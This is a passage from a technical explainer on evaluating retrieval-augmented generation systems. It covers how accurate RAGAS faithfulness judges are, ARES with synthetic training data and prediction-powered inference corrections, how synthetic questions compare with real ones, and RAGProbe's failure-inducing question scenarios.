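A metric succeeded on a pair if it gave a higher score to the option the annotators preferred. Es and colleagues compared RAGAS with two simpler uses of the same model, GPT-3.5. In both, they gave the model a definition of the quality, then asked it either to score each option from 0 to 10 or to pick the better option directly.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
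|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Direct score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct choice between the two | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50, so GPT-3.5 was close to useless when it had to choose directly. Splitting the task into small steps clearly helped it. Part of the gap may come from ties, which the 0-to-10 method often has to break at random because its scores are coarser than those of RAGAS.

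The figure of 0.95 is weaker evidence for the faithfulness score than it seems. GPT-3.5 wrote the alternative answers without seeing the page, about events later than its training data, so it could only guess or say something general. Almost any reasonable method should be able to tell such an answer from one drawn from the page. In practice, a developer has an answer that did come from the context, with perhaps one unsupported claim among four, and needs to know whether 0.75 is the right score, which pairwise choices do not test. There were also only 50 questions, so each pair counts for two percentage points.

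These results are dated because GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and judges have changed more than the formula has. But the comparison made RAGAS the standard baseline, and ARES and RAGBench both measured their own judges against it.

### How accurate faithfulness judges are now

Roychowdhury and colleagues tested the metrics on 715 questions about mobile network standards, each with one retrieved passage. When GPT-3.5 both generated and evaluated the answers, faithfulness averaged 0.94 if the search had found the right passage and 0.68 if it had not. After reading the intermediate outputs, they concluded that faithfulness generally agreed with manual evaluation, despite the uneven splitting of answers into statements, but that answer relevance and context relevance were too unreliable to interpret.

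Tamber and colleagues ran a harder test a year later, with human labels for summaries from four datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful summaries it rejects, so guessing gives 50 per cent. One model split the summaries into claims, and each judge then checked the claims. The judges that were language models used the RAGAS prompt.

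| Judge, checking claim by claim | Average over four datasets | FaithBench only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 58.9% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 67.4% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 65.4% | 57.9% |

FaithBench is deliberately difficult, since it uses articles on which existing detectors disagreed. Even so, the averages are far below the 0.95 on WikiEval. Claim-by-claim checking did not help here, as GPT-4o reached 77 per cent with two other prompts that had it judge the whole summary at once. Splitting text into claims helped GPT-3.5 in 2023, but it does not seem to help stronger models automatically. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation from fact-checking, which is that splitting helps when each claim comes with its own matching evidence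 and the verdicts are reliable, and otherwise has no effect or makes the results worse. RAGAS shows the judge the whole context for every claim, rather than evidence matched to that claim.

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, got much better results with their own judge, FaithJudge. It is given other summaries of the same article with human annotations attached, and with o3-mini it reached 84 per cent on FaithBench. But people must first annotate answers from the same documents. The method could suit a company whose customers keep asking about the same few manuals, but it would hardly suit a system that searches the web.

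Some of the errors come from the human labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are, although the usual definition requires all of them to be. Five open models judged summaries sentence by sentence, and a person checked 492 of the sentences. The best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, disagreed with the person on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 29 per cent. They then looked at summaries that the original annotators had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. On review, 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. A strict judge can therefore lose accuracy on such datasets by correctly rejecting summaries that the annotators accepted.

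Yu and colleagues report an even larger gap in RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers with labelled errors. When annotators rechecked 408 of its answers, the number of stretches of text marked as unsupported rose from 86 to 865. On the corrected labels, Vectara's HHEM, which scored whole answers in this test, caught only 27 per cent of the unfaithful answers, though it raised no false alarms. The open version of HHEM was trained partly on RAGTruth, so the missing labels may have trained it to miss errors. Yu's detector splits answers into claims and checks each one against parts of the context, then against the whole context. It caught 72 per cent of the unfaithful answers with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 98 per cent with the newer GLM-4.7. Of the answers it flagged, about 15 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 19 per cent with GLM-4.7 were false alarms.

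Levy and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of RAGAS, using version 0.4 with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Two people scored 50 answers from 0 to 1, following the same definition as the judge. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at 0.83 and 0.77 with the judge's. The judge came within 0.1 of the first person's score for 54 per cent of the answers, whereas the two people came that close to each other for 80 per cent. Rehman and colleagues found similar results with GPT-4o mini. Scores for single questions differed from the human scores by 0.06 to 0.16 on average, but the averages over 30 questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.08. RAGAS is therefore accurate enough to detect a large change in a system, but its score for a single answer is not reliable.

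Two good judges may also disagree. Levy and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 answers, and the two models' scores were within 0.1 of each other for 66 per cent of them. On a different sample of 220, the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 was only 0.44. They also took pairs of answers with close RAGAS scores from 12 versions of a RAG system and had language models compare them. The models judged 79 per cent of the pairs to be ties, and the resulting ranking of the versions correlated at −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. Because the pairs were deliberately close, these results do not discredit larger differences in RAGAS scores, but a gain of a few hundredths in faithfulness is not a reason to prefer one version over another.

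### Faithful is not the same as true

A faithful answer can also be false. If the recipe site's passage had said that rice keeps for five days, an answer that repeated this would be wrong, but RAGAS would still give it full marks for faithfulness, however bad the page was.

In the telecom study, experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Between 74 and 79 per cent of the answers with a faithfulness above 0.7 were correct, depending on the model that wrote them, so at least a fifth of the answers that looked well grounded were wrong. A score that compared the claims with a reference answer did better, with 87 to 96 per cent correct. Using faithfulness as well made almost no difference for high scores, but it helped to identify wrong answers. When both scores were below 0.3, 84 to 89 per cent of the answers were wrong, against 72 to 79 per cent when only the comparison with the reference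 was that low.

Brabant similarly found that faithfulness scores from several libraries, including RAGAS, correlated only weakly with human ratings of answer quality. He had expected this, because the judge is not given the correct answer.

Faithfulness can rise while answers get worse. Levy and colleagues made search harder by enlarging a document collection from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents. In one of their standard pipelines, average faithfulness rose from 0.74 to 0.79, while the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 16 to 9 per cent. The question set was small and exact matching is a strict test. But they point out that a model given vaguer passages may write vaguer answers, which are easier to support and less useful.

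Faithfulness can fall while answers become more accurate. Roychowdhury and colleagues trained a model further on telecom material. On questions where the search had returned the wrong passage, its average faithfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.58, but its agreement with the reference answers rose from 0.24 to 0.36 because it had learned enough to answer some questions without the passage. A developer who looked only at faithfulness would have kept the original model, which was wrong more often. Roychowdhury and colleagues would have preferred the system to decline to answer when the passage was no help.

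## Training judges on synthetic data in ARES

ARES trains its three judges on the developer's own collection, whereas RAGAS sends a general-purpose model the same prompts whatever the documents are about. Training a classifier usually takes thousands of labelled examples, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a language model write them. The developer supplies the passages, at least 150 human-labelled outputs, and at least five example questions with answers.

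### Writing the training data

First, FLAN-T5 XXL, an open language model with 11 billion parameters, takes a few examples and a passage and writes a question that the passage answers. It then takes a second prompt with the question and the passage and writes the answer. From the food agency's passage in the rice example, it might produce the question "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and the answer "One day."

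The software then searches the corpus with each new question and drops the question unless the passage it was generated from ranks first. This removes garbled questions and those that many passages could answer. It probably also removes short, vague questions of the kind that real users ask. Nothing checks whether the answers are true, so an error in the corpus is treated as a correct answer in the training data.

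A judge also needs examples that it should reject. ARES makes equal numbers of weak negatives, which are easy to spot, and strong negatives, which are harder:

| Judge | Weak negative | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | A random passage on another subject, such as sharpening knives | Another passage from the same food agency page |
| Faithfulness and answer relevance | An answer written for another passage | An answer that contradicts the passage, such as "Five days" |

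If a collection has only one passage per document, the strong negatives for context relevance come from the ten passages that a BM25 search finds most similar to the original passage.

Some of these labels are likely to be wrong. A second passage from the food agency's page may also give the storage time, especially if neighbouring passages overlap, but the judge will learn to reject it. The negatives for faithfulness are answers that are wrong throughout, but the rice answer in the running example has three supported claims and one unsupported one. The judge has to catch partly supported answers like this without having trained on any.

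The contradictory answers also serve as negative examples for answer relevance, so ARES trains its judge to reject "Five days" as an answer to the question about rice. RAGAS leaves such errors to its faithfulness metric, so the two frameworks' answer relevance scores measure different things.

### Three classifiers

Each judge starts as a copy of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a language model with 304 million parameters that is suited to classifying text. It takes the question, the passage and the answer together as input and gives a yes-or-no verdict on context relevance, faithfulness or answer relevance. After each pass through the synthetic data, the software tests the judge on the human-labelled examples and stops training after three passes without improvement. Training takes several hours on a graphics processor with about 32 gigabytes of memory, after which the developer pays no fee per verdict.

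ARES scores a system by the share of its outputs that the judge accepts. One unsupported claim should therefore make the judge reject the whole rice answer, which RAGAS scores 0.75. If every answer had one unsupported claim among four, the system would score 0 for faithfulness with a perfect ARES judge and 0.75 with a perfect RAGAS judge.

### Correcting the average with human labels

The judges make mistakes, which may be biased in one direction, and a few hundred human labels alone give only a rough estimate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the judges' scores with the human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers in fields such as proteomics and astronomy, who have many machine predictions and few measurements.

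For an average, the method is simple. The judge scores *N* unlabelled outputs, and both the judge and people score *n* labelled ones. The labelled outputs show how far the judge's average is from the human one, and PPI subtracts that difference:

Estimate = judge's average on the *N* outputs − (judge's average − human average) on the *n* outputs

The 95 per cent confidence interval around this estimate is:

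± 1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human) ÷ *n* + variance of judge ÷ *N* )

In an invented example, a judge passes 80 per cent of 2,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled outputs it passes 84 per cent, while people pass 76 per cent of the same outputs. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 80 − 8 = 72 per cent.

The width of the interval depends on how often the judge disagrees with the human labels. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 200 outputs, with the judge too generous on 18 and too strict on 2. The variance of the difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is then 20/200 − 0.08² = 0.0936, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The interval is ±1.96 × √(0.0936/200 + 0.16/2,000), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give 76 per cent, plus or minus 5.9 points. Without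 a judge, the developer would need about 330 labels to reach 4.6 points.

More unlabelled outputs would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the disagreements on the labelled ones. Even an unlimited number would shrink the interval only to 4.2 points. A worse judge makes the interval wider. With 60 disagreements, 38 one way and 22 the other, the correction would still be 8 points, but the interval would be ±7.7 points, and the developer would have done better without the judge.

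A later version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable. Its estimate is the average of the human labels plus λ times the difference between the judge's averages on the unlabelled and labelled outputs. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels.

The savings in labels can be modest in practice. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports tests on two question-answering systems that cite sources. The best ordinary PPI method narrowed the intervals to 91 and 86 per cent of their width with labels alone, about the same effect as adding 21 and 35 per cent more labels. Existing methods with adjustable weights reached 83 and 79 per cent, and a new method that tailors its use of the judge's scores to the task reached 76 and 69 per cent.

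In the worked example in the ARES documentation, the judge does not reduce the number of human labels needed. It agrees with the human labels 77.5 per cent of the time. With 300 labels and 4,421 unlabelled examples, ARES estimates a pass rate of 61.2 per cent, close to the true 60, with an interval from 55.4 to 66.9. That is a margin of about 5.8 points either way, whereas 300 labels drawn from the same outputs would give a margin of about 5.5 points without a judge.

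### Do the labels come from the right outputs?

Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee these intervals if the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same source, and if the judge is independent of both. They also give versions for some cases where the samples come from different sources. A developer who labels whichever outputs look suspicious breaks the first condition. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation still assumes that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results.

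ARES does not fully meet either condition. It uses the same human labels to decide when to stop training and to measure the judge's errors, so the judge may score slightly better on them than on new data. The effect is probably small, because the labels affect only the stopping point.

The more serious problem is that one set of labels serves several systems. In their main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared nine systems with 300 labels, 78 per cent fewer than the 1,350 needed to label 150 outputs from each. The nine systems had success rates from 70 to 90 per cent by design, so the labelled set could match the success rate of at most one of them. The ARES documentation has the same mismatch. Its quick start guide makes a labelled file from a set in which half the examples are positive, and another page uses a labelled file of the same name to correct scores for a set in which 60 per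 cent are positive.

In the invented example, a correction measured on one system gives the wrong estimate for another. Of the 200 labelled outputs, the judge accepted 150 of the 152 that people passed (98.7 per cent) and 18 of the 48 that they failed (37.5 per cent). At those rates, it will pass about 68 per cent of the outputs from a second system that is right only half the time. Subtracting the same 8 points gives an estimate of 60 per cent, plus or minus 4.7, and the true figure of 50 is far outside that interval. The correction is too small because the worse system produces more bad outputs for the judge to accept.

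Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this situation and found that the PPI estimate becomes biased whenever the labelled outputs have a different true pass rate. They recommend an older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which uses the judge's two accuracy rates:

Estimate = (judge's pass rate + accuracy on bad outputs − 1) ÷ (accuracy on good outputs + accuracy on bad outputs − 1)

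For the second system this gives (0.681 + 0.625 − 1) ÷ (0.987 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.50, which is correct. But the method usually gives wider intervals than PPI, and the labels it needs may not be worth their cost. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for this method to beat using the same number of human labels directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest.

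The Rogan-Gladen estimator also requires the judge to be equally accurate on every system, which is often not the case. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, with one set of labels for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at 14.9 points.

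This matters for ARES because ordinary PPI with one shared set of labels subtracts the same number from both systems' scores, which leaves the gap between them exactly as the raw judge measured it. To correct the gap, a developer must label outputs from each system. For nine systems at 150 labels each, that is 1,350 labels, which ARES was meant to avoid.

### Ranking nine mock systems

The tests of ARES date from 2023 and compare it with GPT-3.5 and an early version of RAGAS, 0.0.18. The comparison of judges is now of historical interest, but the tests also show that a judge can rank systems well and still make many errors.

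Saad-Falcon and colleagues built mock systems from six question-answering, fact-checking and dialogue datasets. A mock system is a set of questions with passages and answers, some correct and some deliberately wrong. They made nine for each dataset, ranging from 70 to 90 per cent correct in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so they knew the true ranking.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how well the judge ranked systems with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems the judge puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a single swapped pair gives (35 − 1)/36 = 0.94. They counted a tau above 0.9 as a success.

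These are the averages over the six datasets:

| Method | Context relevance: tau | Context relevance: accuracy | Answer relevance: tau | Answer relevance: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES (300 labels in all) | 0.92 | 83% | 0.92 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, with the same PPI correction | 0.82 | 75% | 0.90 | 73% |
| RAGAS | 0.87 | 23% | 0.79 | 74% |
| 150 human labels per system, no judge | 0.81 | – | 0.86 | – |

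Accuracy is the share of individual verdicts that match the correct label. On context relevance, ARES beat RAGAS by 60 percentage points in accuracy but by only 0.055 in tau, a difference of about one swapped pair in 36. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a tau gap of 0.065, but the scores in their table average to 0.055.) RAGAS could get most verdicts wrong and still rank the systems almost as well as ARES because the mock systems differ only in how many bad examples they contain. A judge that accepts good passages even slightly more often than bad ones will tend to rank such systems correctly.

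The 23 per cent for RAGAS is probably due more to how its scores were converted into verdicts than to RAGAS itself. Its context relevance score is low even for a good passage, so any cut-off that suits a yes-or-no judge would reject most good passages. The 83 per cent for ARES is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that accepted everything would be right 70 to 90 per cent of the time on these sets.

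The test also favours ARES because the wrong examples were random passages and answers from the same Wikipedia document or an unrelated one, much like the negatives ARES trains its judges on. The test did not cover faithfulness, because the datasets contain no answers that people had marked as unsupported.

The number of human labels had a large effect. Saad-Falcon and colleagues repeated the ranking on three of the datasets with between 25 and 400 labels. Averaged over both measures, tau was:

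| Human labels | Average tau |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.94 |
| None (uncorrected judge) | 0.88 |

ARES gives 150 labels as the minimum, but with 150 the ranking was worse than with no correction. A developer who only wants to rank systems needs about 300 labels before the correction helps.

The correction changed the rankings, which is odd because subtracting the same number from every score keeps their order the same. The software may have drawn a different sample of labels for each system, which would add random noise when there are few labels. The number of labels may also have affected the judges, because ARES uses the labels to decide when to stop training.

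The confidence intervals are a better guide than tau to what ARES can distinguish. With 300 labels, they were usually 6 to 12 points wide in a related test, whereas neighbouring mock systems were 2.5 points apart. ARES ranks systems by the midpoints of their intervals, so it can put two systems in the right order without giving good evidence that one is better.

### Real systems and real answers

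Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ranked ten working RAG systems on three datasets. Nine combined one of three search methods with one of three language models, and the tenth was an older system from Facebook. ARES averaged a tau of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.99 for answer relevance, against 0.76 and 0.84 for RAGAS. The ARES confidence intervals contained the true score more than 95 per cent of the time.

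This is stronger evidence than the mock systems provide, because the systems made these errors themselves. But each system retrieved one passage per question, and the ten systems shared only four search methods, so the test of context relevance was smaller than it seems. An answer counted as correct if it contained the dataset's answer, which tests correctness more than relevance.

For faithfulness, they used AIS, a benchmark in which people had marked whether answers were supported by a passage. With 200 human labels per dataset, the results were:

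| | Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 707 | 510 |
| Share that people found faithful | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 62.5% | 84.0% |

Both estimates came within 2.5 points of the true values, although the judge was wrong on more than a third of the dialogue answers. This accuracy came mostly from the human labels. On the news summaries, a judge that called every answer faithful would have been right 85.9 per cent of the time, more often than the trained one. With error rates this high, the PPI formula gives wider intervals on both datasets than the 200 labels would give alone. The test therefore shows that PPI can correct a poor judge's average, but it does not show that the judge improved the estimates. Nor does the correction help a developer identify which answers are unfaithful.

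Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried replacing the human labels with 500 labels from GPT-4. Average tau on three datasets fell from 0.92 to 0.83. GPT-4 labels cost far less than human ones, but PPI then corrects the judges' scores towards GPT-4's labels, including the wrong ones.

### Where the judges stop working

A judge trained on one collection can sometimes rank systems that use another. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues moved judges between Wikipedia questions, fact-checking, news and other texts, tau stayed between 0.78 and 1.00. However, a judge of answer relevance trained on Wikipedia questions was right on only 28.4 per cent of fact-checking examples. The corrected ranking still had a tau of 0.89, so a developer who saw only the ranking would not have noticed how often the judge was wrong.

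Larger changes also made the ranking unreliable. Judges trained on English Wikipedia questions reached a tau of 0.33 on other languages, 0.28 on finding code and 0.38 on extracting facts about entities. A tau of 0.33 means that about two pairs in three were in the right order, compared with half for guessing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list extracting web pages and citations among the changes that the judges cannot handle, though the test they report for this group used entities. For each such change, the developer needs new passages and examples from the new domain, which an AI search service could hardly supply for every subject and language it handles.

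### Do synthetic questions rank systems as real ones do?

ARES uses synthetic questions to train judges. Many developers also test their systems on synthetic questions, because they have no real ones before launch. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compared tests that use synthetic questions with tests that use real ones.

Synthetic questions work fairly well for comparing search methods. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four collections, two public and two from the software company Pega, and compared them with about 100 human questions per collection. They did not apply ARES's check that a question must retrieve its own passage. They tested four versions of a RAG system that differed only in how many passages they fetched and how strictly they filtered them. Rankings by word overlap with the reference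 answer agreed well between synthetic and human questions, with an average tau of 0.84 for one measure and 0.67 for another. These figures are rough because four versions form only six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

The RAGAS context precision score was an exception, with an average tau of 0.08. On synthetic questions, the best passage was nearly always ranked first, so every version scored well. On most of the human question sets, one passage was often not enough, and the version that retrieved only one did worse. The synthetic questions generally avoided this problem because a model wrote each one from a single passage.

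Synthetic questions did much worse at comparing language models. When van Elburg and colleagues kept the search fixed and changed the model that wrote the answers, the two rankings often agreed little, and tau was negative for some measures and collections. They suggest that the simpler synthetic questions suited some models' style, and that GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions and was also one of the models compared.

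Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, found a similar advantage in search. They used a TREC collection with 51 human and 31 synthetic questions, for which both people and GPT-4 had labelled passages for relevance. Systems scored 0.21 higher with GPT-4's labels than with human labels on a standard ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Search systems built on GPT models gained slightly more than others on a second measure. The ranking of the systems changed less than their scores, with moderate to high tau. *STCALIR* (2026) found similar agreement for Algerian legal documents, where 11 search systems ranked much the same with partly synthetic relevance labels as with human ones, with a tau of 0.82 to 0.89.

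The difference between real and synthetic questions is clearest in a study of a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 questions generated with Google's Gemini Notebook to 322 collected from a survey of students. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. For example, the generator would ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student would write "Timetable?" The ARES filter would probably have removed a question like "Timetable?"

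Three search set-ups found the right source among their top five results for 82 to 90 per cent of the synthetic questions, but for only 53 to 55 per cent of the students' questions. A slower method that combines keywords with embeddings did better on the synthetic questions and lost that advantage on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik call this a reversal of the ranking, but the difference on the students' questions was only three out of 165, so it is closer to a tie. The slower method took eight times as long as the fastest one.

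A baseline that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5 per cent on the students' questions, the same as the best search method. A quarter of these questions concerned a single page, the academic calendar. The survey may have exaggerated the effect, since people filling in a form write less than people who need an answer.

Almost half of the students' questions, 157 of 322, had no single page that could answer them. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Synthetic questions always have an answer because a model writes them from a passage, so they never test whether a system declines to answer when it should.

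Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, in addition to the synthetic ones. This need not mean much extra work for a developer who uses ARES, because people have to label 150 or more outputs anyway. If those outputs answer real questions, the correction will at least reflect how the judges behave on the questions users ask.

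## Generating questions that make a system fail in RAGProbe

Like ARES, RAGProbe uses a language model to write questions, but the developer chooses in advance what kind of question to generate. Some kinds are deliberately difficult, and one consists of questions with no answer in the corpus.

### The six parts of an evaluation scenario

An evaluation scenario is a recipe for one kind of question. Its six parts determine which text RAGProbe uses, how it writes the question and what counts as a good answer. Sivasothy and colleagues define them as follows for a question whose answer is a number and for a question that the corpus cannot answer:

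| Part | Question about a number | Question without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of documents | Ten at random | Ten at random |
| Splitting | At line breaks, into passages of 3,000 characters that overlap by 150 | The same |
| Choice of passages | One at random per document, from those that contain a number | Every passage in turn |
| Prompt | Instructions for this kind of question | Instructions for this kind of question |
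| Prompting strategy | One prompt with one example | Several prompts, each using the result of the one before |
| Criteria for the answer | Correct, relevant, complete, consistent with the expected answer | Admits not knowing, does not then attempt an answer, includes nothing that addresses the question |

Going through every passage is expensive, so Sivasothy and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the unanswerable questions and GPT-4 for the rest. They wrote six scenarios, and developers can add their own by filling in the six parts:

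| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. A number | "What was the total attendance for the 1982 World Series?" |
| 2. A date or time | When Jamaica introduced its National Insurance Scheme |
| 3. Multiple choice | "Which nation hosted the 2014 Winter Paralympics?", with four countries to choose from |
| 4. Several questions on one document | Three questions about a paper on human language |
| 5. Several questions across documents | The site of the 1924 Winter Olympics, the producer of a track on an album, and the first member of baseball's 50 home run club |
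| 6. No answer in the corpus | "Explain quantum mechanics?" |

The first three come from earlier studies of language models, and the other three from a list of seven ways RAG systems fail, which two of the RAGProbe researchers had helped write.

### From question to verdict

RAGProbe has three components: a question generator, an evaluation runner and an answer evaluator. In the number scenario, the question generator might pick the food agency's page on leftovers, choose a passage that contains a number and have GPT-4 write "How many days does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" with the expected answer "1". The evaluation runner then logs in to the system, sends the question and collects the reply. The answer evaluator, a language model with a prompt adapted from an OpenAI template, compares the reply with the expected answer on four criteria. "One day" would pass all four, and "five days"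 would fail on correctness.

An answer that misses any criterion counts as a failure. In one real case, the question asked for the ISBN of an economics book. The system replied that its context did not contain the number and suggested a library database. The number was in the corpus, so the answer failed on correctness.

RAGProbe evaluates only the final reply, so its results don't show whether the search or the model caused a failure. Its strict rule also gives a system that answers two of three combined questions correctly the same verdict as one that answers none.

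### Failure rates in five systems

Sivasothy and colleagues took ten documents from each of three corpora: Qasper (research papers), Google Natural Questions (Wikipedia pages) and MS MARCO (web pages). RAGProbe wrote 30 questions per scenario, and they put all 180 to five popular open-source systems with default settings. These are the shares of answers that failed:

| Scenario | Quivr | Danswer | Ragflow | Verba | Rag-stack | All five |
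|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 17% | 43% | 50% | 43% | 73% | 45% |
| Date or time | 20% | 30% | 43% | 30% | 77% | 40% |
| Multiple choice | 17% | 17% | 27% | 17% | 70% | 29% |
| Several questions, one document | 100% | 70% | 80% | 40% | 100% | 78% |
| Several questions, several documents | 100% | 70% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| No answer in the corpus | 17% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 65% |

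The systems used different language models, all of them now old, so the table is weak evidence of which software is best. Rag-stack ran a small open model, which may be why it failed most of the simple questions too.

Danswer failed all 30 unanswerable questions. Sivasothy and colleagues read its replies and found that it had answered from the model's training instead of declining to answer. RAGProbe penalises this behaviour only in the sixth scenario, so a model that learned in training who hosted the 2014 Winter Paralympics passes the multiple-choice question even if the search returned nothing useful. *RARE* (2025) makes a similar criticism of RAG tests in general, arguing that unchanging sets of general-knowledge questions favour models that rely on memory.

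Combined questions have high failure rates partly because a system fails if it gets any part wrong. A system that gets 40 per cent of single questions wrong will get at least one of three wrong 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent of the time, provided the errors are independent. The same calculation, using each system's average failure rate for numbers and dates, gives 74 per cent for Danswer, 85 for Ragflow and 98 for Rag-stack. Their actual failure rates for several questions on one document were 70, 80 and 100 per cent, so combining the questions does not seem to have made them harder. Quivr failed every combined question, although the calculation gives 46 per cent, so something in its design probably cannot handle them. Verba failed only 40 per cent, well below the calculated 74.

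Some of the questions were also flawed. The example for the fifth scenario includes "Who produced track 3 of the album?" without naming the album. The model that wrote the question had the passage, but nobody could answer it from the question alone, so failing to answer it is not a fault in the system being tested.

### The comparison with RAGAS's question generator

The RAGAS library can also generate test questions, and Sivasothy and colleagues ran 180 of them through the same five systems. RAGProbe's questions produced more failures on every corpus:

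| Corpus | RAGProbe | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 60% | 37% |
| Google Natural Questions | 53% | 37% |
| MS MARCO | 62% | 42% |

Sivasothy and colleagues tested these differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired measurements differ consistently in one direction. The p-values were 0.25 for the three corpora and 0.0625 for the five systems. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers concluded that the differences might be due to chance.

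The test needs at least six pairs to give a p-value below 0.05, so it could not have done so with three or five. If there is no real difference, each pair is equally likely to favour either side, so the probability that all *n* pairs favour the same side is 2/2ⁿ. That is 2/8 = 0.25 for three pairs and 2/32 = 0.0625 for five. RAGProbe's questions caused more failures in every pair, so the p-values were as low as they could be.

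The individual answers are better evidence. On average, 58 per cent of answers to RAGProbe's questions failed, compared with 39 per cent for RAGAS's questions. With 180 questions on each side, the gap is nearly four times its standard error, even counting each question once rather than once per system. The difference is almost certainly real, although 24 of the RAGAS questions had no valid expected answer, which makes the comparison less reliable.

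RAGProbe's first three scenarios had an average failure rate of 38 per cent, almost the same as RAGAS's. All the additional failures came from combined and unanswerable questions, which made up half the test. A larger share of these questions would have widened the gap between the two tools' failure rates.

The April 2025 conference version of the paper reports that RAGProbe triggered 77 per cent more failures per system. That figure appears to be the average of the five systems' relative increases, so it is strongly affected by Danswer, whose failure rate rose from 21 to 55 per cent. The overall failure rate rose by about 51 per cent.

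Sivasothy and colleagues also compared how many of the questions were valid, meaning that a search with the question found the passage it came from. Between 90 and 98 per cent of RAGProbe's questions were valid, compared with 85 to 93 per cent of those from RAGAS. This test is much like the filter in ARES, and it does not establish that a question is clear or that its expected answer is right.

### Are harder questions a better test?

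A high failure rate is useful if the failures reveal weaknesses that users would run into. There is some evidence that unanswerable questions do this, since almost half of the students' questions in Kucia and Gawlik's Warsaw study had no page that could answer them. Sivasothy and colleagues offer no similar evidence that people ask three unrelated questions at once. Generated questions can also be hard for reasons that do not arise with real users. In one large category of the Warsaw study, class schedules, the search did better on the students' questions than on the generated ones. The students typed broad keywords that matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were too complicated.

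Hard questions can also be poor at telling systems apart. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, measured both properties for 895 generated questions from a competition in which every team used the same document collection and language model. They used a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a system answers correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

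Here θ is the system's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. If *a* is large, a small difference in skill makes a large difference to the result. If *a* is 0, strong and weak systems have the same chance, and if it is negative, the weak ones do better.

Questions that drew on two documents were harder than those that drew on one, with an average difficulty of 0.09 against −1.08. But their average discrimination was −0.21, against 0.06. (The paper's labels for easy and hard questions conflict in places, but difficulty has a correlation of −0.97 with average scores, which supports this reading.)

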